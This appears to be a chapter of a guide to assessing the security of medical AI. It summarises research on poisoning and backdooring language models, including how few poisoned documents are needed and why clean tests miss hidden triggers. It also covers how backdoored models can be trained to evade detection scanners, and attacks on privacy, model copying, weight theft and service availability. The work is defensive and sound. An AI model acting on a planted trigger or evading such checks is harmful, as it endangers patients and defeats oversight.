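Earlier research on poisoning language models generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it.

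Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

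The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to teach each model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then compared each model's output with and without the phrase, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a narrower task). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples an attack needed.

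A high percentage of trusted data therefore shouldn't reassure an assessor. If 99.99% of a 260-billion-token dataset came from trusted sources, the remaining 0.01% would be 26 million tokens, about 60 times as much text as the 250 documents contain.

The study is limited because it tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the triggers would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The figure also doesn't apply to the X-ray tool, which is a different kind of model.

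### Whether later training removes a trigger

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger could still cause a harmful action, and the larger models were more vulnerable.

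This behaviour took far more than 250 documents to plant reliably. With 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. It worked on 20% with 200 times as many documents.

More encouragingly, later training on clean data reduced the effects of poisoning in two other studies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how poisoned public discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After the models were trained as assistants on clean data, those with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this shift, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean data about people's preferences deactivated a trigger that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning.

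Researchers planted different behaviours at different stages of training in these studies, so the results don't settle whether larger models are safer, but they show that a provider can't assume later training will remove a trigger.

### Why clean test accuracy can't rule out a trigger

Suppose the X-ray tool detects 91% of urgent findings normally and none on scans with the attacker's mark. If t is the share of urgent test scans that carry the mark, then:

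**measured detection rate = 91% × (1 − t)**

If no test scan carries the mark, the measured rate is 91%, the same as for an untampered tool. Testing more scans without the mark wouldn't reveal the tampering. Even if one urgent scan in 1,000 carried it, the rate would fall only to 90.9%. With 2,000 urgent scans, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the trigger. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

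An assessor can test marks or phrases that seem suspicious, but can't test every possible one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. The earlier calculation from 300 trials without a failure doesn't help either, because it applies only to the conditions from which the assessor drew the trials.

### Checking the training data

Source records let the assessor trace each batch of data to whoever supplied it. For training data from public sources, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to document where they obtained the data and how the model uses them. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned, the developer can check whether the training set includes pages from that site. But a record can be accurate even if the source was poisoned, and ETSI accepts that developers are likely to discover poisoned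 data only after training, if at all.

Access logs show who changed the data after collection. The assessor can compare every label change with the provider's list of approved corrections and ask about any that aren't on it. For example, one account might have changed 100 labels from urgent to normal in a single night. Logs are less useful against someone who is authorised to make changes, or an administrator who can delete entries. Kressel and colleagues say that such controls make insider attacks harder to carry out and easier to identify but can't eliminate the risk.

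A second radiologist can also recheck a random sample of labels, though the sample may need to be large. Suppose an attacker changed 100 labels in a training set of 200,000 scans. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the radiologist would have to check about 6,000 scans.

Automated screening can narrow the search. The assessor converts each scan into a short list of numbers, uses those numbers to find the most similar scans, and sends the scan to a radiologist if its label differs from most of theirs. This works best when poisoned scans look unusual or have plainly wrong labels. Hu and colleagues point out that poisoned text can read like ordinary prose, which leaves filters little to detect. A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If it removed 99% of them, an attacker who planted 25,000 would still get 250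 into the training data.

Screening can also introduce dataset bias, because portable scans are rare in the training data and a filter may flag them as unusual. A person should therefore review flagged scans before the provider deletes any.

### Checking model files and software

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters even one parameter in the model file, the hash changes. The hospital can therefore calculate the hash of its installed file and compare it with the one the provider published.

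This comparison fails if the attacker can replace the published hash too. A digital signature gives better protection, because only someone with the provider's secret key can create a valid one. But neither method can show that the file was sound when the provider hashed or signed it. If the training data contained a trigger, every hospital would receive a correctly signed model with the trigger inside. Kressel and colleagues raise a similar concern about component lists, citing the attack on the software company SolarWinds. In that attack, discovered in 2020, hackers tampered with the company's build process, so customers received malicious updates with valid signatures.

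Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Some formats allow program code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so the hospital should scan a downloaded file before opening it and, where possible, choose a format that stores only numbers. The scan looks for dangerous code, so it can't find a hidden trigger, which consists of parameter values that look like any others.

The assessor should also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions. An AI version also lists models and datasets. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the hospital can look up whether its tool is affected. The list doesn't show that the components are safe, and it is useless for any that the provider left out. In 2025, Kressel and colleagues noted that these lists weren't yet widely used.

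### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Researchers are developing tools that look for triggers directly. One scanner starts by letting a language model write freely, in the hope that it will reproduce poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this first step on a model whose hidden trigger is text expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

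*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's parameters for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, although traces of it remained in the parameters. As with adversarial inputs, an attacker who knows about a defence may be able to evade it.

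*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes triggers as difficult to detect and remove, and stresses the need for several overlapping defences. If a scanner finds a trigger and the assessor can reproduce the bad behaviour, the provider should withdraw the model. A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

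The hospital should therefore also limit the damage a trigger could do. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions and checking its actions before they take effect. When the language model rewrites a radiology report, a separate program could check that every urgent finding in the original also appears in the patient's version. This could catch an omission caused by a trigger, a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake.

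### Controlling retraining data

Retraining gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the system after the original checks are over. If the provider retrains the X-ray tool on the hospital's recent scans and reports, it should keep the new data separate until someone has checked their source and labels. It should also keep the previous model and its data so it can go back to them if something goes wrong.

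Mixing new data with plenty of trusted data isn't a reliable safeguard. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. In one set of runs, a model trained only on poisoned examples showed the planted behaviour, answering in German, at most 2.0% of the time. The model learned the behaviour when the mixture included clean number sequences, but never answered in German when the clean data was only general instructions. The experiment is too specialised to predict what would happen to an X-ray model.

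Before releasing a retrained model, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent scans. If they disagree on 150, a radiologist can review just those. Many will be improvements, but a cluster of scans from one machine or department that only the old version flagged would need an explanation. This comparison can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the 10,000 scans, or one that both versions share.

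### What the European standards require

ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It covers AI systems from design to disposal and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). An assessor needs to keep the two apart, because a provider can meet every requirement and still ignore useful advice:

| Subject | Requirement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep a full inventory, including how assets depend on each other | Make sure a known good state can be restored |
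| Threats | Analyse threats, including when settings change | Cover AI-specific attacks such as poisoning |
| Public training data | Document where they came from and how the model uses them | Record at least the source and the date and time of collection |
| Outside components | Assess the risks and justify using poorly documented ones | Check that outside providers follow the standard |
| Testing | Test security before release and re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Use independent testers and treat a major update as a new model |
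| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour |

ETSI's standard also requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. It sets no numerical thresholds. A developer could re-run every evaluation on clean data without finding a trigger. Since only EN 18286 had legal effect under the AI Act by October 2026, following ETSI's standard doesn't create a presumption that a system meets Article 15.

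The draft written for that purpose is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It requires providers to identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures, test them and document the results. For both data poisoning and model poisoning, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also covers tests of resistance to poisoning and their acceptance criteria. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so it would cover the leaflets that the hospital's language model uses.

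If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while trigger detection is so unreliable, but an assessor should ask for evidence that the alternative works. The text may change, because DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026.

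CEN-CENELEC's draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, which providers must handle under other standards. An assessor who used only the draft could approve a tool whose training data had been carefully checked but which ran on a server with a known, unpatched flaw. An attacker who took over that server could replace the model, change the threshold and delete the logs without needing to poison the training data.

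For the X-ray tool, the assessor should therefore begin by checking accounts, software updates and access to the model file. Its training scans come from known hospitals, so an outsider would usually have to break in somewhere to alter them. But anyone who publishes text online might influence the training data for the hospital's language model. The hospital can't inspect all of that text, so the check on urgent findings in each patient's letter matters more for the language model.

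## Checking what an attacker could extract or shut down

An attacker can do harm without altering anything. They could use the X-ray tool's outputs to learn about patients in its training data, copy the model, or overload the server so that no scans get flagged. The map of assets and attackers from the tampering checks applies here too, but the tests are different.

### Whether a patient was in the training data

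Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It works because models are often slightly more confident about cases they were trained on. The harm depends on what membership reveals about the person. The X-ray tool's training scans came from ordinary hospitals, so membership reveals little more than that a patient had an X-ray at one of them. If a model were trained only on records from an HIV clinic's patients, membership would reveal a diagnosis.

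The usual test is the likelihood-ratio attack, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. For the X-ray tool, the assessor would:

1. Train 200 reference models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 of them learn from any given scan.
2. Collect each model's score for that scan, then fit one bell curve to the scores from models that learned from it and another to the rest.
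3. Get the tool's own score for the scan and see which curve makes that score more likely.

If the two curves have means μ and standard deviations σ, the attack's AUC for that one scan is:

**AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) ÷ √(σ_in² + σ_out²))**

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose an unusual scan scores 2.0 on average when it was in the training data and 1.0 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The AUC is about 0.92, so an attacker could usually tell whether the scan was in the training data. For an ordinary scan with averages of 1.05 and 1.00 and the same standard deviation, the AUC is 0.53, barely better than guessing.

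### Why the average is the wrong measure

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks on 100,000 people. The first gives certain answers about 100 of them and random guesses about the rest, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both give about 50,050 correct answers, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it exposes 100 people.

The assessor should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. For example, this could be the share of people in the training data whom the attack finds when it wrongly names at most one in 1,000 people who weren't in the data. One simple attack that Carlini and colleagues tested was right 60% of the time overall but found nobody at this false-positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits EU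 data protection law, under which the test is what an attacker is "reasonably likely" to achieve.

Medical models show the same pattern. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited models trained on seven clinical datasets, with 200 models per dataset. On average, the attack's success was close to guessing, but it worked almost perfectly for a few patients. On a dataset of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest model to one in ten for the largest. Groups that were rare in the training data were often over-represented among the most exposed records. The assessor should therefore report the exposure of portable scans separately.

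Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that models with similar diagnostic performance can leak very different amounts. They trained small classifiers on top of existing image networks, using a public collection of chest X-rays. The last column of the table applies a formula for precision, the share of people named by the attack who really were in the training data. Here p is the share of candidates who were in it, set at 10%:

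**precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)**

| Image network and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 34% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 76% |
| RAD-DINO, larger classifier | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 93% |

With RAD-DINO, the larger classifier leaked far more than the linear one and was no better at diagnosis. Shorter training also reduced leakage. Removing information about sex, race and age from the image data did not reduce it, although this narrowed some differences in missed diagnoses between age groups. A provider therefore can't assume that work to reduce bias also protects privacy.

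The assessor needs 10,000 or more scans from outside the training set to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With only 1,000, the threshold would depend on a single scan.

### How much harm membership inference can do

In *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) consider membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to have a precision of at least 95%, which isn't reached on any of the three models in the table at that false-positive rate. They also argue that if the training data cover only part of a population, a patient can plausibly deny being in them, and if the data cover everyone, membership isn't secret.

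Near-certainty is a reasonable requirement for proving something about a person, but a blackmailer or an insurer might act on a 76% chance. A stronger argument for discounting the risk is that the attacker usually needs to have the patient's record already. Anyone who has a patient's chest X-ray would learn little from the X-ray tool. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) therefore treats the attack as far more worrying if it works with much less information. Knolle and colleagues found such a case in emergency-department records, where some patients stayed highly exposed even if the attacker knew only basics such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

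### The dispute over language models

Early studies reported that membership inference worked well on large language models, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which were in the training data, with articles from after 2023, which couldn't have been. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier that counted words and never consulted the language model found 94.7% of the old articles at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best attack proposed with this test. The attacks could therefore have been detecting the age of the text rather than whether the model was trained on it.

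Wang and colleagues removed this difference by using models whose developers had published the order of the training text. Partway through a model's training, they compared text it had just been trained on with the text that came next. Six published attacks, tested on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Those attacks used little compute because they trained no reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training more than 4,000 models to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. With typical training, in which the model sees each text once, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 depending on the model. Training one model on the same text ten times raised the attack's AUC on that model from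 0.57 to 0.80.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 attacks on a family of open models, matching the two sets of text for wording, quality and date where possible. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, which needs little computing power, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far a file-compression program can shrink it. It scored only 0.59 on text from the first stage of training, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues tested, but 0.78 on the next stage, which included curated maths problems. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two sets, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

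These results are compatible because membership inference is weak on web text used once in training and stronger on small, distinctive collections used repeatedly. If the hospital's provider fine-tuned the language model on a few thousand patient letters, those are the letters to test. Removing patients' names wouldn't be enough to protect them. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack AUC of 0.79 on a diagnosis-coding model trained on 8,066 de-identified clinical notes.

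### Extracting memorised text

In an extraction attack, someone gets a language model to reproduce text from its training data. The attacker doesn't need to have the text already, so a successful extraction can do more harm than membership inference.

To test whether an attacker could extract letters from the training data, the assessor can give the model the first 50 tokens of a letter and check whether it continues with the next 50. The provider can also add letters about invented patients to the data before training, so the assessor can look for leaks without handling real records.

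Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the other. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Famous books are much easier to extract. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people reconstructed certain books almost completely from models with downloadable weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial models. Most attempts recovered near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, though the output often diverged after that. These results don't show that a patient's letter would leak as easily, because popular books probably appear many times in web text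 and a letter may appear only once.

If a test finds no leak, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts to extract one letter, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 230 times would have a 90% chance of getting the letter.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. During training, developers usually cap each record's influence on the parameters and add random noise. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two training sets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible models. The guarantee is:

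**P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ**

In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much including one record in the training data can change the probability of any outcome. If ε is zero, including the record makes no difference apart from δ, a small allowance that developers often set at about one divided by the number of records. If ε is 1, including the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, again apart from δ.

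The same inequality limits membership inference, because naming someone is one such outcome:

**true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ**

If δ is ignored and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members when ε is 1, or 2% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the formula allows a rate above 100%, so it sets no limit at this false-positive rate. An assessor therefore learns very little from a provider that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε.

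The assessor also has to check whether the guarantee covers a single record or all of a patient's records. If it covers a single record with an ε of 1, a patient with five X-rays has an ε of 5, and the limit rises from 0.27% to about 15%. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with an ε of 1 per record, the attack did better than the record-level limit for some patients.

More noise gives a smaller ε but can also lower accuracy, possibly most for rare groups. The assessor should remeasure the detection rate on portable scans after private training. Running the membership attack is also worthwhile because a result above the limit would reveal a mistake in the implementation, although a result below it wouldn't prove the implementation correct.

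Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from the model, but it doesn't protect the original scans if someone steals them from the provider's server. The assessor should therefore also check how the provider encrypts stored data, who has access to it and when the provider deletes copies.

Other controls limit what users can learn from the outputs. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* suggests rounding the scores, and the X-ray tool could show only a flag instead of a score. Both measures make attacks harder, though some attacks need only yes-or-no answers. The EDPS recommends role-based access, multi-factor login, logs and limits on the number of requests. Request limits do little against membership inference, because the attacker may need only one answer about each patient.

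### Copying a model through its answers

Copying a model usually takes many queries, so query limits and logs are more useful here. A competitor could send scans to the X-ray tool, record its answers and train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. An unauthorised copy costs the provider money and lets attackers develop adversarial inputs without anyone noticing.

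To test whether an attacker could copy the tool, the assessor trains copies on its answers to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scans, then compares each copy with the original on new scans. The assessor should count how many of the tool's flags each copy reproduces and how many it adds. Overall agreement would be misleading because the tool flags only about 6.7% of scans, so a copy that never flagged anything would agree with it about 93% of the time. Even if the copies are poor, a cleverer attacker might make a better one from the same number of queries.

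In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a limit on each account could easily miss them.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes traffic spread across cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused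 Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The advisory says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. This error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were copied or when.

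The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, comparing records across companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Altering answers would be dangerous in a medical tool, because a hospital mistakenly suspected of copying would get wrong flags. Monitoring accounts also can't catch everyone. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is hard to stop.

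A daily query limit would considerably slow copying of the X-ray tool. The hospital produces about 274 scans a day. If the provider set a limit of 400, someone misusing the hospital's account could send about 126 queries a day, so 100,000 queries would take more than two years. But a major accident could push the hospital past 400 scans, so exceeding the limit should alert a person rather than block scans automatically.

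### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the model file, which contains the parameters or "weights", doesn't need to send any queries. They can also remove the model's safeguards, and the provider can't revoke the stolen copy.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

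| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations when the theft is a top priority |

The provider of the X-ray tool might aim for level 3, because an employee could take the file to a competitor. A company with one of the world's most capable models has reason to aim higher.

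The assessor begins by finding every copy of the model file, including those on backups, test servers and engineers' laptops, and listing the accounts that can read each one. The assessor then tries to move a dummy file of the same size out of the network to see whether anyone notices. If the network limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a 500-gigabyte language model takes more than four days to copy out, but a 100-megabyte X-ray model takes 80 seconds. Small models therefore depend more on isolation, such as a server that can return flags but can't send files.

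If testers fail to steal the file in two weeks, this is evidence that it is safe from attackers of similar skill and patience. The test can't confirm level 5, because few testers have the resources of a state.

### Exhausting capacity or budget

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, often by giving it too much work. Some inputs take far more work than others, so a few requests can be enough. Suppose the X-ray tool normally takes 20 seconds per scan, so it can process 180 scans an hour, and the hospital sends about 11. If an oversized or damaged image can occupy the tool for ten minutes, six such images an hour will block everything else. The tool therefore needs limits on file size and processing time as well as on the number of requests.

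The assessor should send the largest permitted files, damaged files and sudden bursts of requests to a test copy of the system, along with ordinary scans. The assessor should judge the result by the ordinary scans, for instance by requiring that 95% of them get a result within five minutes.

Language model providers often charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so an attacker can also exhaust the hospital's budget. Suppose a normal letter costs 2 cents, but a very long referral with hidden instructions to write as much as possible costs $2. A thousand such referrals would cost $2,000. A spending cap would limit the bill, but once the hospital reached it, patients would stop getting letters. Separate caps for each sender and a maximum length for each answer reduce this problem.

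These tests cover only those computationally demanding inputs that the assessor thought to try. They also can't show how the system would perform under more traffic than the tests could generate.

### Relying on one outside provider

The tool may also become unavailable because the company that hosts it has an outage, goes out of business or suspends the hospital's account. The assessor should use the contract's availability figure to estimate how many patients outages would affect. The tool flags 1,820 urgent findings a year, or about five a day. If it works 99.9% of the time, about two of those findings a year would arrive during an outage and wait in the ordinary queue. At 99%, about 18 would. Outages during busy periods would affect more.

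A second provider helps only if it doesn't depend on the same cloud company, network connection or login system as the first. Its model also needs separate testing, because it may miss different findings. During a short outage, it may be safer to fall back on radiologists reading all portable scans within an hour, as the hospital already requires.

The hospital should test its fallback in a recovery drill. Staff disconnect the tool at a quiet time, switch to the backup procedure and later restore the system from a stored copy. The assessor records how long the failure goes unnoticed, how long restoration takes, and whether the restored tool has the correct model version and threshold. After a six-hour outage, about 70 scans would be waiting, and the tool could process them in less than half an hour.

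A planned drill on a Tuesday morning may go better than recovery from a real failure on a Saturday night, when fewer staff are present. Ransomware attackers, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, could also encrypt a backup on the same network, so a drill that uses such a backup is a poor test of recovery from ransomware. At least one drill should therefore start from a backup that the hospital keeps offline.

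## Combining the findings into a judgement on the whole system

The assessor of the X-ray tool now has detection rates for two kinds of machine, a noise curve, the results of several attacks and the recovery time after an outage. These results are in different units, and no single one is enough to decide whether the hospital should use the tool. CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft on risk management, prEN 18228, describes a process for getting from such findings to a decision, and it measures everything by harm to people.

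### From hazard to harm

The provider starts from the tool's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. It then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. With the risk scenario added, the earlier chain for a missed collapsed lung looks like this:

| Step | X-ray example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The flag is missing |
| Risk scenario | The tool scores a portable scan just below the threshold on a busy night, and the scan joins the ordinary queue |
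| Hazardous situation | A patient with a collapsed lung is waiting, and nobody knows it is urgent |
| Harm | The patient deteriorates before a radiologist opens the scan |

One hazard can have several scenarios, so problems with training data, robustness and security can each leave the same patient waiting. The assessor can sometimes add up the harm from these scenarios.

The European Commission's method for assessing product risks has a separate step for identifying who is at risk. Adding this step is useful when assessing the X-ray tool, because falsely flagging one patient's scan endangers another patient, whose scan moves down the queue.

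The provider compares each estimated risk with criteria that it set in advance. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires one set of criteria for individual risks and another for the overall residual risk, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level for either. It does require the provider to consider the state of the art, which it defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If similar tools on the market detected 93% of urgent findings on portable scans, a provider whose tool detects 85% would have trouble defending its risk as acceptable. The wording may still change, since the German comment period on the draft ended only in November 2026.

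### Estimating the harm from missed findings

The tool misses 180 urgent findings a year among the new hospital's 100,000 scans. To turn misses into harm, the assessor needs the chance that a miss causes serious harm. Suppose it is 5%:

**expected serious harms = missed findings × chance of serious harm = 180 × 5% = 9 a year**

With the training hospitals' mix of machines, the tool would miss 120 findings, so the expected number would be 6. If radiologists at the new hospital read every portable scan at once and so prevent the harm from misses on those scans, 3 remain:

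| Scans | Urgent findings | Missed | Expected harms | Expected harms with immediate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machines | 1,200 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Portable machines | 800 | 120 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 180 | 9 | 3 |

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Urgent findings are equally common on both kinds of scan, and the tool's detection rates are exactly 95% and 85%.
- A miss has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, whichever machine took the scan.
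- Radiologists read every portable scan at once and find everything the tool missed.
- Reading portable scans first doesn't make the other scans more dangerous to miss.
- False flags harm nobody.

The 5% is invented for this example, and in a real assessment it would probably be the least reliable number. If radiologists' estimates ranged from 2% to 15%, the expected harms would range from 3.6 to 27 a year. The comparison between the two mixes of machines is more reliable, because the new hospital has 50% more expected harms at any percentage that is the same for both kinds of scan. The percentage may be higher for portable scans, because the patients who need them are sicker. If it were 10% for those patients, the total would be 15.

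The benefit of the reading rule is also uncertain. The hospital's actual rule allows an hour, and if a third of the harms on portable scans happened within that hour, 5 would remain instead of 3. The hospital takes about 110 portable scans a day, so reading them first could delay other scans. If the delay raised the chance of harm from a miss on a fixed-machine scan to 8%, those misses alone would cause 4.8 expected harms.

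Nine is also an average. If harms occur independently, the number in a given year will usually be between 4 and 15, and there is about a one-in-five chance that it will be 6 or fewer. The hospital therefore can't confirm the estimate by counting one year's injuries.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool also needs to know how much harm to expect without it. All 2,000 urgent findings would wait in the ordinary queue, which at 5% means 100 expected harms. Most of the 9 expected harms with the tool are ones it fails to prevent rather than ones it introduces. But this comparison assumes that radiologists don't come to neglect unflagged scans. If they did, each urgent finding the tool missed would be more dangerous than it would have been without the tool.

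### Risk controls and the overall residual risk

VDE, a German technology association, describes three stages of risk control in the standard. The provider should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and rely on instructions and training only for the risks that remain. Article 9 of the AI Act seems to set a similar priority, although VDE states that it doesn't. The article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those they can't eliminate (reproduced in AESIA's guide to risk management, 2025).

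For the X-ray tool, a safer design might mean retraining on more portable scans. If this raised detection on those scans from 85% to 90%, the expected harms without the reading rule would fall from 9 to 7. A protective measure might be software that detects very noisy images and sends them straight to a radiologist. The reading rule helps most in this example, but the provider can only give it as an instruction. Some hospitals won't have enough radiologists at night to follow it, so the provider shouldn't assume in its own estimate that every customer will.

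The provider also has to verify that each control is in place and works. At the hospital, the assessor can check how long portable scans wait to be read. If radiologists read only 90% of them in time, about 12 missed findings would remain unprotected, and the expected harms would be 3.6 instead of 3.

The overall residual risk needs its own check, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 3 expected harms a year from any one cause and at most 4 overall. Misses on fixed-machine scans account for 3. Outages lasting 1% of the year would delay about 11 findings that the tool would otherwise have flagged on those scans, adding about 0.6 expected harms. An image feed that loses 1% of scans would add another 0.6. Each cause is within its limit, but the total is about 4.1. Repairing the feed would reduce the total to 3.6. According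 to VDE, a provider that can't make the overall residual risk acceptable may not put the system on the market.

This addition works because all three causes lead to the same kind of harm, but a leak of patients' records can't sensibly be added to a delayed diagnosis. StandICT.eu notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that they are lacking for other risks. CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Until there is a settled practice for these other risks, the assessor should judge them separately and not let a good detection rate compensate for a privacy breach.

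### Why security findings don't fit this calculation

An attack test measures how often an attack succeeds when somebody tries it. To calculate expected harm, the assessor would also need to know how often people will try:

**expected harms = attacks per year × success rate × harm per successful attack**

If an intruder replaced the model file with one that never raises a flag, about 22 urgent findings a week on fixed-machine scans would lose their flags, even if radiologists read all portable scans immediately. If 5% of those lost flags led to serious harm, there would be about 1.1 serious harms a week until someone noticed. The assessor can calculate this harm, but cannot determine by testing whether the attack will happen twice a year or once a century.

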